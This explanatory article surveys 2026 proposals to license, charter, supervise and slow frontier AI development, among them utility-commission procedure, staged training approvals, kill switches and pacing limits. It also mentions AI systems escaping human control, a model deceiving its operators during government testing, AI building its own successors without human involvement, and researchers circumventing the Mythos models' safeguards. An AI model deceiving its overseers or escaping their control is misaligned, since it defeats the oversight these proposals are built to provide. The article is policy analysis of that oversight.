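# Regulating advanced AI through a public commission: proposals for a slower pace and the evidence for and against them

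## What a public commission for advanced AI would be

A public commission is a standing government body, usually led by several members with fixed terms, that licenses, supervises and sanctions an industry. American states have run commissions for electricity, water and telephone companies for more than a century, and the federal government has others for nuclear reactors, broadcasting and the securities markets. Since 2023 some lawmakers, researchers and company executives have proposed a similar body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It would decide which companies may build the most capable models, inspect their work in progress, and refuse permission when the evidence of safety is inadequate. Many supporters also want it to slow the whole field. The United States has no such body, although in June 2026 its government pushed one company's newest models off the market by other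 means.

### How a commission decides a case

In states with traditional regulation, an electricity company holds a monopoly over its territory and in exchange needs the state utility commission's consent for large investments. If the company wants to build a gas-fired power plant and recover the cost from its customers, it needs a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which is a formal finding that the public needs the plant and that this plant is a sensible way to meet the need.

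The company files an application with its forecast of demand, its cost estimate and the alternatives it rejected. Outside parties then ask to join as intervenors. A typical case might draw the state's consumer advocate, a few factories that would pay the higher bills, an environmental group and a rival power generator. Intervenors can demand the company's internal documents, present their own experts and question the company's. Glosser (2026), in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, describes the proceedings as adversarial. This means a commission with a modest staff need not find every flaw in a forecast by itself, because parties with money at stake also look for them.

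The commissioners then vote on a written order that gives their reasons. They can grant the certificate, refuse it, or grant it on conditions such as a ceiling on cost. A losing party can go to court, where judges ask whether the commission followed its statute and had evidence for its findings, but mostly do not review the engineering judgments. The commission still has some control afterward, because it sets the retail rates through which the company recovers its spending. It can also disallow spending that was not prudent, meaning not reasonable given what the company knew at the time.

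Some of this would not carry over well to AI, though the procedure would transfer more easily than the subject matter. A utility accepts its commission partly because it gets a protected territory and a fair chance of recovering its costs, and AI developers have neither. Demand forecasts, though imperfect, rest on decades of meter readings, while nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters to forecast from.

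AI companies already appear before utility commissions over electricity. By Glosser's count, 27 states had legislation pending in early 2026 on how to price and connect very large new customers, which include most modern data centres. Idaho's unusually explicit statute allows a new customer drawing more than 50 megawatts to get service only under a contract the commission has approved, and requires it to pay its full share of the infrastructure costs. These commissions decide who pays for electrical infrastructure but have no say over what a company trains in its data centre. An AI commission would govern the training and release of AI systems.

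### Four tools that the debate mixes together

People who call for "an FDA for AI", "a utility commission for AI" or "bank-style oversight" are asking for different things.

Public utility regulators license companies, control their prices and investment, and require them to serve all customers, mainly to stop monopolies from overcharging or neglecting people. A regulator of AI companies might review their prices and require them to sell access to every lawful customer. Neither measure makes a model safer, and a duty to serve could make it harder to turn away a suspicious buyer. Control of investment is more relevant to a slowdown, since training a frontier model depends on buying enormous amounts of computing power.

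A charter is public permission for a company to exist or do business on stated terms, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it. Banks operate under charters. In March 2023, New York's Department of Financial Services closed Signature Bank, which held a state charter, over a weekend. Because a charter covers the whole company, including its managers and internal controls, it is an imprecise tool for handling a dispute about one model.

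Approval regulation forbids anyone to make or sell a product until a public authority has accepted evidence that it is safe. It differs from other regulation because the company must show that its product is safe, rather than the government having to show that it is dangerous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines in the United States this way. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, floated a similar approach for AI models in spring 2026, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

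Under continuous supervision, regulators monitor a company over time rather than making a single decision about it. Examiners from the federal banking agencies, for example, work with the largest American banks all year, read internal risk reports and tell managers, usually in confidence, what to fix. The AI counterpart would be embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access inside an AI company. They could notice problems between releases that an approval office would probably miss if it saw only finished models.

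One industry can come under several of these at once. For a nuclear power station in a traditionally regulated state, the state commission judges whether the plant is needed and what price to allow for its power, while the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactor and keeps resident inspectors on site.

A law that only requires disclosure is weaker than any of them because the company doesn't need anyone's permission to train or release a model. The company writes and publishes its own safety plan and reports accidents, and officials can punish it for a missing or false document. Outsiders learn more than they would without the law, and a legislature can strengthen it by adding fines for companies that break their published plans.

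### The terms of the slowdown debate

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, judges in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Because the highest capability keeps rising, legislators tend to set numerical thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A computing threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper.

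A stage gate is a point in development, such as the start of training or public release, that a model may pass only if stated safeguards are in place. For example, a rule could bar a company from starting its next large training run until outside testers have confirmed that the finished model would be hard to steal. Glosser reports that utility regulators are developing something similar for data centres, with phased approvals tied to milestones that the customer has to meet.

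Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. One example is a yearly cap on the growth of training runs. Another is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve later models. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, in the full case without human involvement. Part of this is already happening, as frontier models now write their own internal code, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

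Waiting has drawbacks, and the usual argument for accepting them is option value, the benefit of delaying an irreversible choice because people may learn more first. For example, a utility that puts off building a billion-dollar plant for a year may find out whether the data centre that asked for the power will ever open.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry, or another special interest, instead of the public. A plausible AI case would be licensing rules so expensive that only the three largest developers could meet them, particularly if those three had helped to write them. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics raised a similar concern about even a voluntary scheme, warning in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that pre-release review could favour incumbents and give future administrations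 too much leverage over developers.

### From licensing to slowing down

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above some level of capability, with the power to take a licence away. He cited nuclear technology and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedent. The analogy was loose because that agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license the reactors. Altman had therefore referred to two kinds of institution, a national licensing office and an international inspectorate, and people have often confused them since.

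Licensing then dropped out of serious legislation. California's S.B. 1047 stopped short of licensing but would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown provision. It also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This could reflect a consensus on good practice, or how much the companies' preferences counted.

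The question came back in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly studied some form of review before release. By autumn the debate had widened from security to the pace of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a global slowdown in advanced AI, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Associated Press reported that many industry leaders saw a role for governments in supervising development but did not make clear how much oversight they would accept. That same month, several of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. A slowdown would require more of a regulator than Altman's licence did, because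 the regulator would have to be able to hold back every leading company at roughly the same time.

### Who can block a model in December 2026

Three American states have passed broad safety laws for frontier developers, and none of the laws lets an official block a model. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The Illinois law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, adds annual audits by independent third parties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The first audits are due in 2028. In all three states, the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

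New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Violations, which include a large developer breaking its own framework, carry fines of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

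The act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the office that receives it has no authority to judge whether the model is safe. A company that never files owes $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty, or $365,000 a year for a firm with revenue above $500 million. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which closed Signature Bank, but the office has no comparable power over AI companies.

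The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission is the EU's executive arm, not a specialised regulator like a utility commission. Its AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary, and finally request measures. Under Article 93 of the act, those measures include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. Providers that don't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

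European officials can take a model off the European market, but they cannot make a company wait for approval before release. A company whose model was withdrawn could still train its successor in California. Officials also seem in no hurry to act. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls compliance dialogues with companies its first tool of choice. The unit responsible is small, according to Christoph, and one outside report urged the EU to expand it to at least 160 staff by 2030.

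The US federal government's written policy is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, invites developers to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had still not published it by October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

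Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department still sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreign users at short notice and disabled both models for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies the legal grounds as a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence, and calls their use on an AI model novel. Two weeks later, a second letter let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The Center is a critic of the administration,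 but the GPT-5.6 launch supports its view that companies now wait for a government signal.

An American official can therefore block a model, at least when export-control law provides a basis, but the procedure has almost nothing in common with the power-plant case. By public accounts, the Commerce letter followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Unlike an export-control letter, a commission proceeding would have required that company to file testimony and the commissioners to publish their reasons, and it would have let Anthropic challenge the testimony and other parties join the case.

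Congress could write a different procedure, and Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several pending bills would create powers to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, though Associated Press found no consensus in early December on what a final law would contain. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate.

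## Proposals to charter AI companies or regulate them as utilities

In 2026 three politicians on the American left published plans that would give public officials power over whole AI companies, including who owns them, who sits on their boards and what other businesses they may run. Legal scholars had already argued for treating parts of the industry like a utility. All of them worry a great deal about concentrated private power, so the provisions that would make AI safer or slower are mixed with others meant to limit that power.

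### A federal charter for every AI company

On October 1, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act. It has not been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), and it does not yet define "AI company".

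Companies would need a charter to do AI business in the United States. Those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also police compliance and run federal testing. Charter fees would pay for the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

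In *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), Jayapal's office compares the proposed charter to those of national banks. The comparison fits small companies better than large ones. National banks get their charters from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury bureau that applies published criteria. Congress once chartered a large bank directly, the Second Bank of the United States, for twenty years from 1816. Renewing the charter became a central issue in the 1832 presidential election. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal, and the federal charter lapsed.

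Large AI companies could expect similar politics. Unlike a utility commission, Congress does not have to hear cross-examination, give written reasons or show a court its evidence. Congress could also refuse a charter by not acting, so a company could lose its right to operate because of an unrelated dispute. The $1 billion threshold is also low, since many companies worth about that much train no frontier model. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

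A chartered company would have to give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The three directors could ask difficult questions and read internal documents, but on most large boards the others could outvote them.

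Jayapal's bill would require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities and win federal approval before release. Officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing them afterward. Companies would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. Jayapal's office calls this a "government-controlled kill switch", according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

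Such a switch makes sense for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would not work on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run a copy. Taken literally, the requirement would end open-weight releases by chartered companies.

The ultimate penalty is loss of the charter, which would close the company. That penalty may be too severe to use against a firm whose models run inside hospitals and banks. When New York closed Signature Bank, federal officials opened a bridge bank the same weekend so that depositors could still reach their money. A charter authority for AI would need a similar way to continue service, perhaps a trustee who keeps existing models running for customers while the company stops developing new ones.

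### Public owners and public directors

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, released the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. It would levy a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in company stock, on AI companies with yearly receipts of $200 million or more from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. The shares would go into a public fund that could not sell them, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

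A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would have a chair, a vice chair and seats reserved for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, and no party could have more than four members. The members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

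This commission would act as an owner, whereas a regulator issues orders under a statute. Shareholders in an American corporation elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, but the board runs the business. So the commission would probably never vote on a particular training run. To stop one, it would have to elect directors who would say no. Half the shares should usually be enough to win an election, because some private shareholders don't vote.

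The source of the money is less clear. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 per American. The fund would not be allowed to sell stock, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends. Private investors would own the other half of each company and collect the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable now.

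Critics also object to state ownership. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the government cannot stay neutral toward companies it owns while it also taxes, investigates and buys from them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, a New Republic article friendlier to Sanders, raises the concern that taxpayers would depend on the success of companies that displace workers and burn a lot of fossil fuel. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, predicted that AI companies would move offshore. To prevent this, the bill would keep taxing a company that moves abroad if its managers stay in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same.

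Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official, published *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) in June while running for the Senate in Michigan, and he won the seat in November. He supports Sanders's fund but told The New Republic that "we also need some control" (*A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*). His plan would have the public appoint or elect half the board plus one at every frontier developer. Those directors could never work for a major technology company afterward. Developers would also have to become public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh the public interest against profit. OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted that form, so changing who picks the directors matters much more.

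El-Sayed's campaign cites Norway's board seats at the energy company Equinor and the public-interest directors of the Federal Reserve banks as precedents. Equinor shows that a state can own a large company for the long term, but it is weaker evidence that public directors restrain a company, since Norway wants the oil and gas revenue.

Public ownership has wider support than public control. President Trump has mused about a government stake in AI companies, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April. But Sanders and OpenAI's Sam Altman were far apart on the size of the stake when they met. AP reported that Sanders dismissed companies handing over 5 percent of profits as a way to "buy off the public". His bill had no official cosponsors at its launch, according to Fortune (2026).

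### Where each plan would split the companies

Structural separation bars a company from owning two kinds of business because owning one gives it power over the other. All three politicians want some form of it, and Jayapal's model is the law that separated commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash. Google is a good test case because it owns a search engine, a cloud business and a frontier developer, Google DeepMind.

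Rep. Jayapal's proposal would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and would bar chartered companies from search and social media. Google would have to split into at least three pieces. Jayapal said on December 1 that Amazon's cloud division would have to divest either its infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). The proposal would also ban cross-ownership of shares and exclusive bundling deals.

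Sanders would make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. An AI company could not hold shares in a non-AI business, lend to it or share officers with it. His purpose is partly fiscal, because the public is supposed to receive half of the AI business and none of the rest. He counts data centres as AI, so Google could keep its models and the computers that run them in one company. It would be hard to decide which parts of a search engine count as AI when it writes its answers with a language model, and 90 days is very little time to do it.

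El-Sayed would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta divest their controlling interests in frontier AI. Google, for example, would lose DeepMind but keep its cloud business. His campaign also criticizes Google's large stake in Anthropic and Amazon's billions in Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are minority holdings, which the companies could probably keep unless the final wording went beyond controlling interests.

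### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The scholarly case for regulating AI companies as utilities comes mainly from two law professors, Tejas Narechania at Berkeley and Ganesh Sitaraman at Vanderbilt. Their paper *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Applications are plentiful, but they depend on a few suppliers of the other three. A handful of firms dominate important parts of chip production, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud. Few companies offer the best models because they are expensive to train. Narechania and Sitaraman propose tools from the law of networks, platforms and utilities, including structural separation, a duty to serve customers on equal terms and price regulation. They want these rules early, because waiting gives the companies time to entrench themselves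 in the economy and in politics.

Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) had earlier described machine learning as a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, and customers want 100 billion answers a year. One company can serve them all for $2 billion. Two companies that each train a model and split the customers spend $3 billion. In this example, the second training run adds $1 billion in costs without serving any more customers, as a second set of water pipes down the same street would add costs without supplying any more homes.

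But the arithmetic assumes that a second model costs as much to train as the first. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the best model is very expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. Each further gain in ability takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach any given level. Followers such as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen can therefore stay close behind at a fraction of the cost, and many of their models are free.

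Goldstein and Salib also reject the idea that AI companies benefit from network effects, as a social media company does when each new user makes its service more valuable to the others. An AI company might benefit if more users gave it more data and so a better model. They argue that progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers in virtual environments that engineers build, so a company with few users can still make a strong model. Both scholars have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, so they are not making an industry case against regulation in general.

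I find their argument persuasive for most ordinary uses of models.

A customer who wants contracts summarised loses little by using a model six months behind the best, and falling prices and rival suppliers protect that customer better than a price-setting commission could. Competition protects customers less well at the frontier, where a bank defending itself against hackers may need the best model available. It would also protect them less well if AI systems took over much of AI research, since the leading company could then pull further ahead of its rivals.

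The case for utility regulation is strongest for chips and cloud computing, which Goldstein and Salib set aside. An open-weight model still has to run on somebody's chips, and Narechania and Sitaraman call open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition. Requiring the big cloud companies to rent computing power to every developer on equal terms would address a bottleneck. It would also help more companies train large models, which is a problem for anyone who wants a slowdown.

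### Why cost-based prices reward building

None of the three politicians appears to want the classic utility method of setting prices, but it is among the scholars' tools and its side effects matter here. A commission that uses it lets a company collect its operating costs plus a fixed percentage of the money it has put into approved plant and equipment:

allowed revenue = operating cost + (allowed return × approved capital)

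Suppose an AI company has $20 billion of yearly operating costs and $100 billion of approved capital, mostly data centres, and the commission allows a 10 percent return. The company may collect $30 billion a year from customers, of which $10 billion is profit. If it builds another $10 billion of data centres that nobody needs and the commission approves them, its allowed revenue rises to $31 billion and its profit to $11 billion. If it instead cut its electricity bill by $1 billion, its allowed revenue would fall by the same amount at the next price review, and it would keep none of the saving after that.

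The company gains from the extra profit only if it can raise money for less than 10 percent. If investors want 7 percent, the new data centres cost $700 million a year to finance and bring in $1 billion, leaving a surplus of $300 million. The surplus equals the amount of capital multiplied by the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital, so it grows as the company adds capital. In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, economists at the RAND Corporation, showed that a company under such a rule will use more capital, relative to labour and other inputs, than the cheapest way of producing the same output requires. Later studies of electricity companies found mixed evidence for the effect, perhaps because commissions review investments and reset prices only every few years.

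For AI, the incentive would be to move faster. A company with spare data centres would have a strong reason to train models on them. AI chips also lose value much faster than power stations do, so the company would have to keep buying new ones to stop its approved capital, and therefore its profit, from shrinking.

The effect depends on customers being unable to leave. An electricity company can collect its extra $1 billion because its customers have no other supplier, but an AI company that raised prices to pay for idle data centres would lose business to rivals. A 10 percent limit could even slow the field, because investors now finance risky training runs in the hope of much larger profits. A commission that refused to approve new data centres would slow AI regardless of how it set prices.

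### What the plans would do for safety and pace

Many of the provisions concern who gains from AI. Jayapal's proposed union rights and tax on companies that profit from personal data, along with Sanders's dividend, might make the industry fairer, but they would do little to delay the next model. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, opens with evidence that models may soon help novices make biological weapons, but its proposals are similarly mismatched to that risk.

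Separation could slow AI development or speed it up. Jayapal's ban on cross-ownership would stop cloud companies from buying shares in developers, which have relied on them for billions of dollars, and reorganising would distract the companies for a while. But she hopes that breaking Big Tech's grip would "allow alternative responsible AI models to emerge", as she wrote in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026). Having more independent developers may be fairer to customers, but it may also make the field harder to slow down.

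Her safety rules would restrict companies more. She would ban them from deploying any model that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. But bans on deployment and approvals before release would still let a company train a dangerous model and use it internally to build the next one. El-Sayed's proposals come closer to preventing this. He would put AI that builds or improves other AI through the same safety review as the models it produces, and limit the ability of AI agents to create more agents. He also wants a treaty that sets a threshold of computing power and includes authority to pause dangerous development.

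Sanders is the most explicit about pace. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down". His commission could in principle influence decisions that release rules don't cover, because directors can question a training run before it starts. But the commissioners would also have to protect the companies' solvency, and every delay to a profitable model would threaten a payment that voters had come to expect. The president would nominate the commissioners, so a president who wanted faster AI could look for nominees who agreed, and they could vote the public's half of the shares in favour of more data centres.

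## Proposals for approval in stages and limits on pace

Rules that apply only at release don't cover training or internal use, so several proposals would add checkpoints before and during training. A few would also limit how quickly one generation of models can follow another. The proposals come from researchers, members of both parties in Congress, a campaign group and the heads of two leading AI companies. They differ most over who may stop a model and what evidence that requires.

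### One model through the approval scheme

The most detailed plan is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. It describes a hypothetical new agency, the Federal AI Administration, inside the Department of Energy. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and sell access to it through a website.

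The process starts with an informal consultation. The company describes the project and discusses with the agency which features and abilities the company could plausibly show to be safe, so that work on the tests can begin early. The only evidence at this stage is a report of how much computing power the company plans to use. Any model above 10²⁶ operations goes through the full process, and the agency can also require it for a smaller model with an unusual design.

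Before training, the agency sets up a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency staff, and the company applies for a training authorisation. The application describes the model's architecture, training data and planned product, and gives the number of operations for each stage of training. It also lists the safety tests the company will run during training and shows that the data centre can resist the kinds of thieves the model is likely to attract.

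In its application, the company must also predict how well the model will score at a series of checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions, and give a range of tolerance around each prediction. It can support the predictions with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. A company that forecasts too high pays for security it doesn't need, while the board may halt a run partway through if the forecast was too low.

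Once the agency authorises the training run, the company starts training and compares each checkpoint's test scores with its forecast. If the scores fall outside the predicted range, the company must revise its later forecasts, and the agency can demand tighter security. If the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and seems likely to improve much more, the board can pause the run.

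Meanwhile the agency and the company agree on the final tests. The agency takes the lead on a certification basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet for its planned use. The company writes a matching plan that names the experiments for each requirement. Aviation requirements can be very exact. Emergency lighting, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft. In the AI version, if checkpoint tests suggested that the model would be able to browse the internet by itself, the agency could require it to obey the files that mark parts of websites as off limits to automated visitors. To pass the gate at the end of training, the company submits both documents and the finished model.

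The company then runs the experiments. Agency staff watch some of them, repeat a sample that the company may not know in advance, and can run their own private tests with full access to the model's parameters. A company that can't meet a requirement can either change the model, which means repeating a large share of the tests, or ask for a narrower permission, such as use by its own trusted employees. Approval comes as a deployment card that states where and how the company may use the model, and any other use is illegal.

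After release, the company and the agency retest the model periodically with the newest methods for drawing out its abilities. The company reports accidents and near misses. Inspectors visit, and the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate or impose a fine.

*Certified Safe* calls five of the scheme's weak points "deep", meaning that approval regulation will need significant further work to succeed. Two concern the exam itself, since nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or how to prove that a model meets each one. The FAA's list, by comparison, is based on decades of flight and many crashes.

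Another serious problem is that a company could secretly use a model the agency hasn't approved, or submit one model and deploy another. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, fitting them with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The computing threshold is also a problem, because by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters was outperforming the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The last of the five problems is the effect of the paperwork on America's lead.

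The scheme was also based on the assumption that developers release a new generation of models every one to two years. Much of its design is meant to save time, for instance by having the tests written while the model trains, but faster releases would leave less time for the other steps.

### Three plans for Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and trained parameters on request. Nobody could release such a model without taking part, but the bill sets no standard that the model must meet in testing. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

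But the bill gives the department no power to block a release because of a bad result, even a finding that the model deceives its operators. The results would inform a recommendation to Congress, due within 360 days, on permanent oversight that could include licensing. The bill also requires the department to prepare options for the approach of superintelligence, including nationalisation. The ban on release applies to access "outside the custody of the developer", so it does not cover internal use. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

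The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with six House sponsors, three from each party (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). His partner on the bill is Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a company's duties would grow with its size. All developers above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

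The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test is looser than requiring the model to be safe, since a very useful model could pass despite a fairly large risk. The verifier wouldn't approve models in advance. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

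The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington, D.C. The act would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. This clause might have blocked the export-control letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June, although the government could have argued that the letter had a different legal basis.

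The act would also replace the main parts of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, supported the bill but found its emergency power too narrow. It asked for tools to make companies fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If the bill does not pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

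ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes an agency much closer to a true commission in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The president would nominate and the Senate would confirm commissioners with staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Industry fees would fund the agency. It would issue separate licences for training a model above 10²⁵ operations, running a large data centre, and building applications on a licensed model. A security board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down.

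ControlAI's plan would require a licence for any data centre with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second, which about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023, can reach. A data centre of that size would need more than three years to carry out the 10²⁵ operations that trigger a training licence, so the computing licence would cover many data centres that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. The plan would also forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which, taken literally, would outlaw the way the leading companies now work.

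### From aviation rules to pacing

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has moved in stages from proposing tests toward proposing limits on speed. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI in a similar way to aircraft, cars and drugs. Models above a computing threshold would undergo mandatory tests for their ability to help with cyberattacks, help build biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that speeds up those dangers. A government agency or private bodies authorised by the government could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei did not name a body to hear appeals.

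Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the framework would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also have evaluators rated and assigned, to keep companies from shopping for the most lenient one.

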